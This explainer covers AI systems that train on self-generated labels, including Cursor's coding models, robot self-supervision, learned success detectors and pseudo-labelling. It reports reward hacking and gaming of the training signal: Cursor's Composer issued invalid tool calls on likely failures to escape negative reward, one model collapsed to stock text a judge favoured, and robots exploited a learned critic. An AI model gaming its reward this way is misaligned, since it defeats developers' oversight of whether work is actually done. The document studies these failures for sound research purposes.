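# Deployed AI systems that label their own training data

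## What is a system that labels its own training data?

Most machine-learning models learn from examples that people prepared in advance by looking at each photograph, sentence or driving scene and writing down the right answer, called the label. A system that labels its own training data produces the labels itself while it is in use. It acts, records some easily collected evidence of how the action went, turns that evidence into a label and trains on it. The retrained version replaces the old one and produces the next batch of data. This cycle is a self-labelling loop, and versions of it run in recommenders, robots, chatbots and coding assistants.

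### One round of the loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs this kind of loop in a feature called Tab. A model predicts the programmer's next edit, and if it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains on the result in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

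In each round, the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing, and the editor then observes what the programmer does. Pressing Tab clearly signals acceptance. Programmers rarely signal a rejection, so the system needs a rule for inferring one. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source copy of the loop, counts a suggestion as rejected if ten seconds pass without a Tab or if the programmer starts editing something else.

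Next, the observation becomes a number. In the simplified scheme that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. That is positive exactly when p is above one quarter. So a model that maximises the score will interrupt the programmer only when it expects to succeed at least one time in four, although nobody wrote that rule down for it. (The production formula also takes in the size of the suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.)

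Retraining then makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and Cursor releases the new version to users. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor works quickly because the update formula holds only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so each update makes the existing data stale. Cursor says the method led the model to make fewer suggestions and users to accept a larger share of them.

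### Target, proxy, label and reward

The target is what the designers want the system to achieve, which here is roughly code that the programmer is glad to have. No instrument measures that, so the system uses the keypress as a proxy signal, an easy-to-collect measurement that stands in for the target. The proxy signal often fails to match the target in small ways. A programmer may accept code with a bug in it, or ignore a good suggestion because the phone rang. The proxy signal becomes a label when the system attaches it to an example to learn from. A reward is a label in the form of a score for an action.

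*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats the gap between what designers want and the proxy a model learns from as the alignment problem itself. It allows that this gap can vanish in one case, when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success. Even then, a gap can remain. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, points out that the checker for the proof language Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem someone had in mind.

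A system can use a label in two ways. The first is supervised learning, in which the label is the right answer and training pushes the model towards reproducing it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion loop that the Chinese company Tencent built this way. The software records the code just before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished working in the gap, and takes the code that is now there. After trimming and filtering, that code becomes the answer the model should have given at the start. This label carries more information than a keypress because it contains the programmer's correction.

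Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward for what it did instead of a right answer. The model makes attempts, and training reinforces the ones that score well. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant has a similar next-edit feature, started with supervised learning and added reinforcement learning for two reasons. First, examples of good edits do not explicitly teach a model what makes an edit bad. Second, supervised learning needs a known answer, whereas a grader can score attempts on the much larger stock of code for which nobody recorded one. GitHub's grader is a large language model that rates edits against written criteria, so the reward in that training comes from a model's rating rather than a programmer's reaction.

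### Where the labels come from

Labels that no annotator wrote come from sensors, users or the system's own judgment. Whether the system can affect each source matters, because training rewards whatever raises the score, including any influence the system has over the scoring.

Sensors are the hardest label source for a system to affect, because retraining a model does not recalibrate a wind gauge. But the system's actions can still change what the gauge measures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. With enough windmills in one area, the wind itself changes and the model no longer holds. A moving system also decides where its sensors go, so a robot gets no reading from ground it avoids. Labels that exist only for cases the system chose are called selective labels.

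Users react to what the system shows them, so their labels depend on its behaviour from the start. A system can also influence which reactions are used for training. Cursor's larger coding agent, Composer, reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and its developers at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward. This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores well on the training signal without serving the target. The developers fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

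When a system labels data using its own judgment, the same model produces the labels and learns from them, so every update to the model also changes the labeller. A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were the correct label. Self-training means training on pseudo-labels or on outputs the model has itself approved. A variant for language models is the majority-vote reward, in which the model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one.

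Adding a frozen judge restores some separation. This second model decides which examples the system learns from and doesn't change during the loop. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested one on small language-model agents that work by day and retrain at night. Under the same nightly routine, some agents learned from the true outcome, some from the simulated user's stated verdict, some from their own reflection, and some from a frozen model that reads the user's reaction. An agent cannot change how the frozen model judges, but it may still learn to produce what that model favors. A judge that reads reactions also has no information about the work that the user didn't have.

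### Three kinds of wrong label

Random noise is error unrelated to what the model did, such as a wrong label caused by a phone call that interrupts a programmer. Gupta and Joshi use a more precise definition from earlier work. Given whether a response was actually correct, a random error is independent of both the question and the response, while a systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. This difference matters because a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

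Systematic bias also includes errors that the model doesn't trigger but that are always in the same direction. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a wind gauge reads too low whenever the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. The wind speed recorded for every storm is too low, and recording more storms will not correct the error. User feedback can be biased in this way too. Kongsilp notes that users are often polite about failure and thank an assistant for trying. Silence is hard to interpret, because a user who ignores a reply may have disliked it or may just have had no reason to respond. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists this lack of definite negatives as one of two basic problems with learning from behaviour. The other is selection bias, meaning that the cases users react to are not a representative sample of all cases.

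Bias can also grow when a model trains on labels produced by the previous model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a loop in which each round adds some examples labeled by people and some labeled by the current model to the training set. Its example is a photo-tagging service with pictures of women who work in health care. Suppose nothing in the pictures shows who is a doctor and who is a nurse, and two thirds of the existing tags read "nurse". The best single guess for any new picture is then "nurse", so the model tags every new picture that way.

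In an invented example of the effect, a data set starts with 300 correctly tagged pictures, 200 of them tagged "nurse". If the model tags the next 300 pictures all as "nurse", the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and after another 300 it reaches 89%. A model that tagged a random two thirds of new pictures as nurses would hold the share steady, but it would be right on only about 56% of pictures, compared with 67% for the first model. In this example the more accurate labeller corrupts the data, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how a loop will behave.

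### Objective drift

Objective drift occurs when, over rounds of retraining, what the system's behaviour in effect maximises moves away from the target. This can happen without anyone editing the reward, and the model need not have a goal in any rich sense. To identify what the behaviour maximises, one checks which quantity keeps going up. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) does this by showing a language model how another model's responses changed during training and asking which objectives the other model appears to be optimising.

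A system can also get worse for more ordinary reasons. It can become less competent, for instance because new training overwrote an old skill, and it will then usually do worse on the proxy as well. The world can also change. When a new release of a programming library makes completions wrong that used to be correct, an untouched copy of last month's model would fail in the same way.

In objective drift, the proxy keeps rising while the target does not. Gupta and Joshi call it a plateau when the true reward stalls as the proxy rises, and divergence when the true reward falls. If the proxy rises only on the training examples, the model may have memorised them, so a rise on new cases is much better evidence of drift. Published figures do not always separate drift from this kind of overfitting. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of self-improving code agents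 in which, in 73.8% of the runs that optimised programs for graphics processors, the reward improved without a matching gain on held-out tests. That figure could include both drift and overfitting.

Drift can also occur without anything that looks like cheating. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a self-driving model that learns to imitate human drivers. Because most driving is routine, the model can improve its average score by predicting more precisely how people position the car on a wide road, even as it gets worse at handling a rare hazard.

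The extreme case is collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same output whatever the input. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the judge, a language model, tended to approve stock openings. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of "model collapse" across 28 publications, some of them in conflict. The definition closest to the one used here is that the variety of a model's outputs shrinks towards nothing.

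Goodhart's law underlies all of this: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart put forward a version of it in 1975. "Target" here means whatever people optimise, which in a self-labelling loop is the proxy signal. YouTube gives an example in an account of its own recommender. Clicks seemed a fair sign that viewers wanted a video, until the company noticed that people looking for real Wimbledon footage were clicking through one misleadingly titled clip after another. In 2012 it added watch time to the signals, and views immediately dropped 20%. But people also stay up late watching things they regret, and the company later surveyed viewers about which videos had been worth watching.

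Goodhart's law describes a risk, not a certainty, and its mildest form does little damage. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and the target and noise follow bell curves of the same width. An item that scores four points above average on the proxy is then, on average, two points above average on the target. Picking high scorers still helps, but by less than the scores suggest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a worse case, in which the target rarely takes extreme values but the mismatch between proxy and target sometimes does. In that case, optimising the proxy too hard makes the target worse.

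### Why operators accept these signals

One reason to build such a system is cost. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) calls large-scale human annotation expensive and slow, and says that asking users for ratings too often can annoy them. A keypress costs nothing and doesn't interrupt the user. Users also produce far more labels than annotators could. Cursor's Tab model, for example, handles over 400 million requests a day. The labels are also recent, and Composer's developers can turn user reactions into a new version in about five hours. Kongsilp adds that for small models on phones, overnight learning on the device avoids both the delay of central retraining and the need to send private interactions elsewhere.

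The best argument for these systems is probably that their training data matches the conditions they work in. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model tended not to edit half-written code and did worse than an off-the-shelf language model. Pull requests leave out the order of the steps, the abandoned attempts, and nearly all the moments when the right move was to leave the code alone. GitHub got a better model by recording volunteers inside the company as they worked. It has since extended training to customers' interactions, including suggestions they accepted or modified, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. Composer's developers make a similar point about simulation, saying that it is fairly easy to simulate a computer but not a person.

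So operators take the errors along with the labels, and at this scale it matters a great deal whether the errors agree. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calculates the effect for majority-vote rewards. The useful signal grows in proportion to the size of the training batch, while unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only with its square root. A batch four times as large therefore halves their weight relative to the signal. Coherent errors, which push the model in a shared direction, grow as fast as the signal, so no batch is large enough to remove them. This calculation covers a single update. A deployed loop makes many updates, each on data that the previous version helped to produce, which raises the question of when errors fade, persist or grow over those rounds.

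## How well can sensors stand in for human labellers?

When a robot drives onto a patch of ground or closes its gripper on a cup, the result is clear within seconds, and a sensor can often record it. Robots are therefore a good test of how well measurements can replace annotators. Sensors work well when the target is physical, such as avoiding collisions, but less well when success depends on something that no instrument on the robot measures.

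### Near-to-far learning

Stanley, a robot car from Stanford University, was an early success. It won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Stanley's lasers measured the shape of the ground, but only a short way ahead. A car at 35 miles per hour covers about 16 metres every second, so relying on the lasers alone would have forced Stanley to drive slowly. A camera shows the road much farther out, but the software needs a way to tell which parts of the picture are road.

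In *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (2006), Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues used the lasers to label the camera's images. The lasers scan the nearby ground, and software picks out a patch that the car can drive on. The software also tracks the car's position and angle to work out where that patch appears in the camera image. It treats the pixels there as examples of road and builds a model of their colours. It then finds matching ground in the rest of the image and marks it as drivable in the map that the car uses to plan its path. As the car moves forward, the lasers supply examples from new ground, so the model can keep up when the road surface changes.

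This method, near-to-far learning, uses a sensor that is reliable at short range to label data for a sensor that reaches farther. Nobody had to describe in advance what a desert road looks like. Dahlkamp and colleagues concluded from the race logs that Stanley could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera.

The scheme depends on the laser labels. *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving* (Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron, 2006) describes the software that produces them, which combines range readings over time and uses statistical tests to separate drivable ground from obstacles. The paper reports that the software worked despite severe sensing errors and identified obstacles with nearly 100% accuracy at up to 35 miles per hour.

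### Robots that label their own attempts

A robot can also label the results of its own actions. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed robot try to pick objects off a cluttered table about 50,000 times over 700 hours. After each try, the robot raised its arm 20 centimetres and used the gripper's force sensor to label the try a success or failure. Pinto and Gupta objected to human labels for this task because a gripper can hold most objects in too many ways for anyone to mark them all, and because people tend to mark the handle of a cup even when other places would work.

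The robot's first 40,000 attempts to grasp objects were random, and about 8% succeeded. A network trained on the results then helped choose another 7,300 attempts, of which 38% succeeded. The failures in this second batch were especially useful for training because many were grips that the network had rated highly. One round of retraining raised the network's accuracy at predicting outcomes for unfamiliar objects from 76.9% to 79.3%, and about 2,000 of the chosen attempts improved it more than 20,000 random ones had. Further rounds added almost no improvement. Using the final network, the robot picked up new objects 66% of the time.

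Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, scaled this up to more than 800,000 attempts, using 6 to 14 robots over two months. They first counted a grasp as successful if the closed fingers were still more than a centimetre apart. This rule often missed thin objects, so they added a second test. The robot photographed the bin while holding whatever it had picked up, opened its fingers over the bin, and photographed it again. If the two pictures differed, the robot had been holding something.

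The researchers then tested the system on new objects, removing each one that the robot picked up. It failed on 17.5% of the first 30 grasps. A hand-engineered system failed on 50.8%, and a version that used the same training data but got no visual feedback while its hand moved failed on 33.7%. More data helped. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed 47.5% of the time, and one trained on the first half failed 25%. Quantity may not explain the whole gain, though, because the later attempts were also better, many of them having been chosen by improved networks.

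*BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) applied the idea to driving. A small wheeled robot wandered semi-randomly for 42 hours, and software labelled the recordings afterwards. Off-road, the software labelled a sudden drop in the motion sensor's readings as a collision. In urban areas, where a crash might damage property, it used a laser reading of a nearby obstacle instead. It labelled strong rocking as bumpy ground. A network learned to predict these events from a camera image and a planned series of movements, and the robot then chose the movements with the best predicted outcome.

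In the urban test, BADGR and a laser-guided robot both reached the goal in all 25 runs, but BADGR had the smoother ride, with an average bumpiness of 8.7 against 13.3, even though nobody had told it to use the paved paths. Off-road, the laser-guided robot sometimes failed to move because it treated tall grass as an obstacle, whereas BADGR had learned that it could drive through some of it. In a new area, BADGR crashed on every trial, but after three more hours of collecting data there, it reached the goal on every trial.

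### Terrain labels today

Current systems get their terrain labels in a similar way. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) uses the Perseverance rover's driving logs, which pair images with measurements of the rover's slip and shaking over hundreds of Martian days. The resulting labels describe how the ground affected this particular vehicle, which a category such as "sand" would not. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) presents a system that learns while the robot drives. The system separates types of terrain by their effect on the robot's body and motion sensors, then links those types to what the camera sees. In tests with two kinds of robot in three environments, it found routes that took less effort than those found by earlier methods.

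The largest reported gain comes from *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for fast off-road driving that uses no human annotation. It learns to fill in the parts of a map that its sensors missed and infers how suitable different terrain is for driving from examples of driving. In hardware tests, filling in the map and allowing for uncertainty together cut navigation errors by 80% and made the vehicle 5% faster. Some of that improvement comes from more careful planning, so it doesn't measure label quality alone.

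### Why a sensor's errors resist compounding

Pinto and Gupta's second batch shows how a sensor keeps these loops from reinforcing the network's mistakes. The network favoured grips that it rated highly, and when it was wrong, the force sensor recorded a miss, so retraining helped correct the error. If the network had labelled the attempts itself, it could have marked the same bad grips as successes and learned to choose them more often.

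Retraining does not change the sensor, so a sensor that mislabels a random 5% of attempts in the first round will still mislabel about 5% in the tenth. In a hypothetical worst case where the model does the labelling, it keeps all its old mistakes and, in each round, also mislabels 5% of the cases it still had right. After ten rounds, about 40% of its labels (1 − 0.95¹⁰) are wrong.

The sensor's error rate stays the same only if the robot doesn't learn to produce more of the cases that the sensor gets wrong. Under Levine and colleagues' first rule, for example, fingers jammed against the side of the bin would count as a successful grasp, because they would also stay more than a centimetre apart. A robot trained on that rule alone might jam its fingers more often, and the share of false successes would then rise even though the sensor hadn't changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*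 (2026) lists a robot that triggers a sensor without completing the task as an example of reward hacking, and advises developers to log real task results separately from the reward. The test with two photographs would catch the jammed fingers, because the bin would look the same before and after they open.

### Faulty sensors and partial measurements

A miscalibrated sensor makes the same error every time. If a laser's actual tilt is one degree off its recorded tilt, it will place ground 20 metres ahead about 35 centimetres too high or too low. Combining many readings, as Stanley's software did, reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next, but it can't correct this one because every reading is off in the same direction. In near-to-far learning, the error also spreads. If the laser marks a ditch as road, the colour model learns to mark similar-looking ground in the distance as road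 too.

BADGR's laser-based collision detector registered grass as an obstacle off-road, so its designers switched to the motion sensor there. Had they kept the laser, every extra hour in a meadow would have added more of the same error and pushed the model further towards avoiding grass. Sensors can also drift with age or wear, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this drift among the practical constraints on robots that improve themselves.

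The best defence against sensor errors is probably a second measurement that fails in a different way. Levine and colleagues used photographs to check the gripper reading. In *Improving Robot Navigation Through Self-Supervised Online Learning*, Sofman, Lin and colleagues (2006) also used their learning system to detect when overhead map data and the vehicle's estimated position were misaligned. Using many robots helps too, as long as their faults differ. The cameras in Levine and colleagues' experiment sat at slightly different angles, so the network couldn't rely on any one of them. But all the robots used the same one-centimetre rule, so adding more would not have fixed the rule's trouble with thin objects.

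Even a perfectly calibrated sensor measures only part of what the label is meant to capture. Pinto and Gupta saw objects slip out of some grasps that had already been counted as successful. Kahn and colleagues state that their robot can learn only about events it has experienced and its sensors can measure. A motion sensor, for instance, will register a kerb but not a bed of tulips.

Labels can also be right for one machine and wrong for another. *FLINT* (2026), which estimates drivable terrain from a single camera, points out that a robot heavy enough to crush brush will label brush as drivable. A smaller robot that learns from those labels will get stuck. Pinto and Gupta's gripper could not close any narrower than 37 millimetres, so its failures with thin objects reveal little about what another gripper could hold.

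### When a model decides whether the robot succeeded

For many household and factory jobs, no simple sensor reading shows whether the job was done successfully. Robots increasingly do such jobs using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One way to improve these models from their own attempts is to have people judge the results.

In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), robots at the company Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts and shorts on their own in two rounds of 300 attempts, and people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. After training on the results, the robots completed 50% more successful folds per hour, with a success rate above 90%. In a stricter version, where the collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. In each round the researchers retrained from the original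 pretrained model instead of the latest one, which they found useful for avoiding drift. People still judge outcomes in much larger deployments, such as the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), where operators label the pooled attempts of 96 robots.

The alternative is a learned success detector, a model that judges from camera images whether the robot has finished the job. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, built one by training a model on human demonstrations to predict how many steps remain until the goal. The reward for an action is the decrease in that number. If the prediction goes from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3, and if the robot then drops the part and the prediction rises to 60, the reward is -23. An attempt counts as a success when the prediction gets close to zero. A frozen copy of the model makes these predictions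 while a separate copy learns to act.

On real robots that push blocks around a table, about 20 hours of this practice raised success from roughly 62% to 87%, and one person could watch over all the stations. The robots also learned to push a banana, which was not in any of the demonstrations, improving from 63% to 85% in about eight hours. These gains depended on the detector. With few demonstrations, the robots barely improved when Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the same starting policy but used a detector that had not been pretrained on web data. In a simulated task of pushing a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so the researchers added a bonus based on the simulator's record. They also found that training beyond the point of best performance could make the robots worse, and they have not established why.

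*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) automates even more of the work. A vision-language model chooses a task that is possible in the current scene, then compares pictures from before and after the attempt to judge whether it succeeded. In a six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to step in only 30 times. Over five runs, the human-judged success rate rose from 55% to an average of 71.9%. The model's own running estimate ended close to that, at 70.4%, but this doesn't prove that it judged each attempt correctly, because false successes and missed successes can cancel out.

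*CriticHack* (2026) shows what can happen when sensors are a poor substitute for human labellers. It trained a simulated robot on a drawer task using Robometer, a general-purpose model for scoring robot behaviour. As described in *Robometer* (2026), the system ends an attempt and marks it as a success when its estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In the drawer task, the estimate passed this threshold in 73% of real successes and 89% of failures in which the robot had acted on the wrong object. Real successes and wrong-object failures both became more common in all five training runs in the main comparison. Training on the simulator's true record of task completion raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged.

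A rough calculation shows how poor the signal was. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. At the rates above, the detector would have correctly marked about 12.6% of all attempts as successes, and wrongly marked about another 12.5% in which the robot had acted on the wrong object, so about half of these labels would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

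The problem affects more than one detector. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models as judges of real robot attempts, and its own 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate overall. It also found that more accurate judges generally produced better robots. Yet *Robometer* reports that this model often gives full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot handles the wrong object, and in *CriticHack* all three training runs that used it as the judge increased wrong-object failures. An average accuracy score can hide this weakness because it doesn't show whether the model's mistakes all reward the same behaviour.

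According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of learned detectors, robotics research has done little to establish how far a robot can train against a detector before the detector's score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task. The survey notes that the evidence on whether a detector resists reward hacking comes from that detector's own developers. It also warns that a statistical guarantee for a failure detector can hold for a fixed robot policy but weaken once the policy trains against that detector.

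## What goes wrong when a classifier trains on its own predictions?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. When it trains on its own predictions, it has no sensor to correct its errors. The method still often works, and it turns large amounts of unlabelled data into training data at almost no cost. When it fails, the classifier tends to grow more confident as it becomes less accurate.

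### The pseudo-labelling algorithm

The algorithm needs a small set of examples with true labels and a larger set without any.

1. Train the classifier on the true labels.
2. Run it on the unlabelled examples. For each one, it outputs a probability for every class.
3. Take the most probable class as the pseudo-label, and keep the example only if that probability exceeds a threshold.
4. Retrain on the true labels and the surviving pseudo-labels together.
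5. Return to step 2 with the retrained classifier.

The threshold is usually high. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 0.95, from the FixMatch method.

Retraining minimises a loss, which for a pseudo-labelled example is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the pseudo-label. The pseudo-label is the class that the classifier already rated most probable, so the loss falls whenever the classifier becomes more confident in its existing prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. For example, if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 96% for a picture of a dog, the loss is 0.041, and raising the probability to 99% cuts it to 0.010.

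The standard measure of a classifier's uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 prediction 0.33 and a 99–1 prediction 0.06. If the system uses its whole list of probabilities as the label, and the label changes along with the prediction, then the loss is exactly this entropy, a link that Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) draw in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. Pseudo-labelling is thus a form of entropy minimisation. It rewards confidence, justified or not. (Some researchers use confidence as a reward for language models too.)

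Rewarding confidence improves accuracy when the boundary between the true classes runs through a region with few examples. A classifier is least sure about examples near its own boundary, so training can reduce the number of uncertain predictions by moving that boundary to a region with fewer examples. If examples of cats and dogs form two separate clusters, the region with the fewest examples lies between them. But if the clusters overlap, or if one class consists of two clusters, that region may lie elsewhere.

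In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found evidence that this grouping matters more than the individual labels. They minimised entropy using only the noisy photos that the classifier initially got wrong. Accuracy on separate photos still rose by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when they used all the noisy photos.

### A worked example

Suppose class A truly consists of the whole numbers from 0 to 8, and class B of 10 and 12. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes. With true labels the averages are 4 and 11, so the boundary falls at 7.5 and the point 8 lands on the wrong side. From then on, the system labels all eleven points itself and retrains.

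| Training | Points labelled B | Boundary | Points on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10, 12 | 7.5 | 8 |
| First retraining | 8, 10, 12 | 6.75 | 7, 8 |
| Second retraining | 7, 8, 10, 12 | 6.125 | 7, 8 |

A third retraining changes nothing, because the boundary at 6.125 gives the points the same labels that produced it. From the first classifier to the last, agreement with the training labels rose from ten of the eleven points to all eleven, while the number of errors doubled.

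A boundary at 9 would classify every point correctly, but the midpoint rule suits classes of similar width, and A is much wider than B. Each point that moves from A to B lowers both averages and moves the boundary further down. The procedure is k-means clustering, a standard way of finding compact groups in unlabeled data. The total squared distance between the points and their group's average falls from 62 to 50 to 42.75. In this small example of objective drift, the true labels determine only where the loop starts, and after that it produces compact groups, whether or not they match the classes.

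This classifier makes the same two errors even with a confidence threshold. Suppose it retrains only on points at least 1 away from the current boundary. At first that excludes both 7 and 8, but without them the average of A drops, the boundary moves to 7, and 8 now counts as a confident B. The boundary then moves to 6.5 and stops at 6.25.

True labels do help. If the system keeps the true labels of 7 and 8 in every round, the boundary stays at 7.5 and the drift stops at one error. The label of 8 does all the work here. Keeping only the label of 7, which the first classifier already got right, would let the boundary slide to 6.75 and leave both points wrong. (Fresh human labels in each round can also put a mathematical limit on bias.)

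### Confirmation bias

A classifier that trains on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, can overfit to the incorrect ones. Researchers call this confirmation bias. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, and tried two remedies.

The first remedy, mixup, blends pairs of photos and their labels, so a training picture might be 70% frog and 30% truck. This discourages extreme confidence, including confidence in mistakes. The second remedy puts at least 16 photos with true labels in every batch of 100. The training set has only 500 true labels, so a batch would otherwise contain about one. The table gives the share of validation photos that the network classified correctly.

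| Method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 47.6% | 88.6% |
| True labels in every batch | 64.9% | 89.1% |
| Mixup | 67.9% | 92.8% |
| Both | 86.3% | 93.1% |

In a separate comparison with somewhat different settings, a network trained on the 500 true labels alone scored about 56%, so plain pseudo-labelling had probably lowered accuracy. The remedies also work less well in some setups. Accuracy fell to 80.6% with 64 true labels per batch instead of 16, and a different network with both remedies reached only 70.5% until Arazo and colleagues added further ones.

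The damage seems to happen early. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a small network on a simple two-class problem. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training rounds, the network corrected few of its remaining errors. Extra labels from a clustering method also helped more at the start of training than later. The number of classes matters too. In the *Self-Tuning* experiments, Wang and colleagues gave FixMatch true labels for 15% of a set of bird photos, and its accuracy dropped steeply as the task grew from 10 species to 200.

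*Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) uses true labels differently. One network, the teacher, produces pseudo-labels, and a second, the student, takes a training step on them. The system then tests the student on examples with true labels and adjusts the teacher towards pseudo-labels that improve the student's result. A teacher that produces bad labels with high confidence therefore gets a worse score, which never happens in the plain algorithm.

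"Meta Pseudo Labels" tested its method on 2,000 points forming two interlocking crescents, with true labels for only six of them. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling misclassified half the points, including some of those six, while the new method separated the crescents. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 categories, the new method reached 90.2% accuracy, beating the previous record of 88.6%. That run used the full ImageNet training set as its true labels, so it doesn't show that the method can work without them.

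### When theory guarantees a gain

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei et al., 2021) proves that pseudo-labelling reduces error under four conditions. The original labeller must be right on more than two thirds of each class. Close lookalikes must rarely belong to different classes. The data must also "expand", which means that adding the lookalikes of any small group within a class, such as the mislabelled examples, must more than triple the group's share of that class. Finally, training must push the classifier to give lookalikes the same answer.

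Under these conditions, enough mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours that requiring neighbours to share a label spreads the correct one. For instance, if at most a fifth of each class is mislabelled, the expansion factor is five and no example has a lookalike in another class, the error at least halves. The eleven-point classifier starts out accurate enough, but its training doesn't include this requirement. Requiring points one unit apart to share a label would have ruled out every boundary below 8.

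Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study a classifier whose data change gradually. At each step, it labels the new data and retrains on those labels. They prove that it can follow the change if the mix of classes stays the same and each class moves only a short distance per step, relative to the margin between the classes. In the same setting, a classifier that skips the intermediate steps and adapts directly to the final data can fail completely. But the guarantee for gradual retraining weakens quickly, because the upper bound on the error at least doubles with every step, and a deployed classifier may take thousands of steps.

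### Classifiers that adapt while in use

Gradual change is common in deployment, as when dust builds up on a camera or fog turns to rain. Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) does this by entropy minimisation. After outputting predictions for each batch of images, it takes one training step to make them more confident, which affects its predictions on the next batch. It adjusts only the layers that rescale signals inside the network, which hold less than 1% of the parameters.

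On ImageNet-C, a set of photos with artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog, Tent classified 56.0% correctly, compared with 50.1% for a method that updated only the averages and spreads used in the rescaling. Tent did badly when the starting classifier was poor. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was applied to photos of house numbers, Tent lowered its accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%.

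A classifier can always reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by putting all the probability on one class. Wang and colleagues relied on adjusting a whole batch at once to prevent this. But a batch also has zero entropy if every image in it gets the same confident label, and Tent moves toward this result on long streams. The 2022 study by Wang, Fink and colleagues tested Tent on photos in 100 categories, with fifteen kinds of image damage in a row. Tent's accuracy was 62.8% on the first kind and 9.6% on the last. A classifier that never adapted scored 58.8% on the last kind.

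Their own method, CoTTA, takes its pseudo-labels from a teacher model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. For difficult images, it averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies. At every step, it also restores a small random share of the student's weights to their original values. On the same stream, CoTTA's average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 39.1% for Tent and 53.6% without adaptation.

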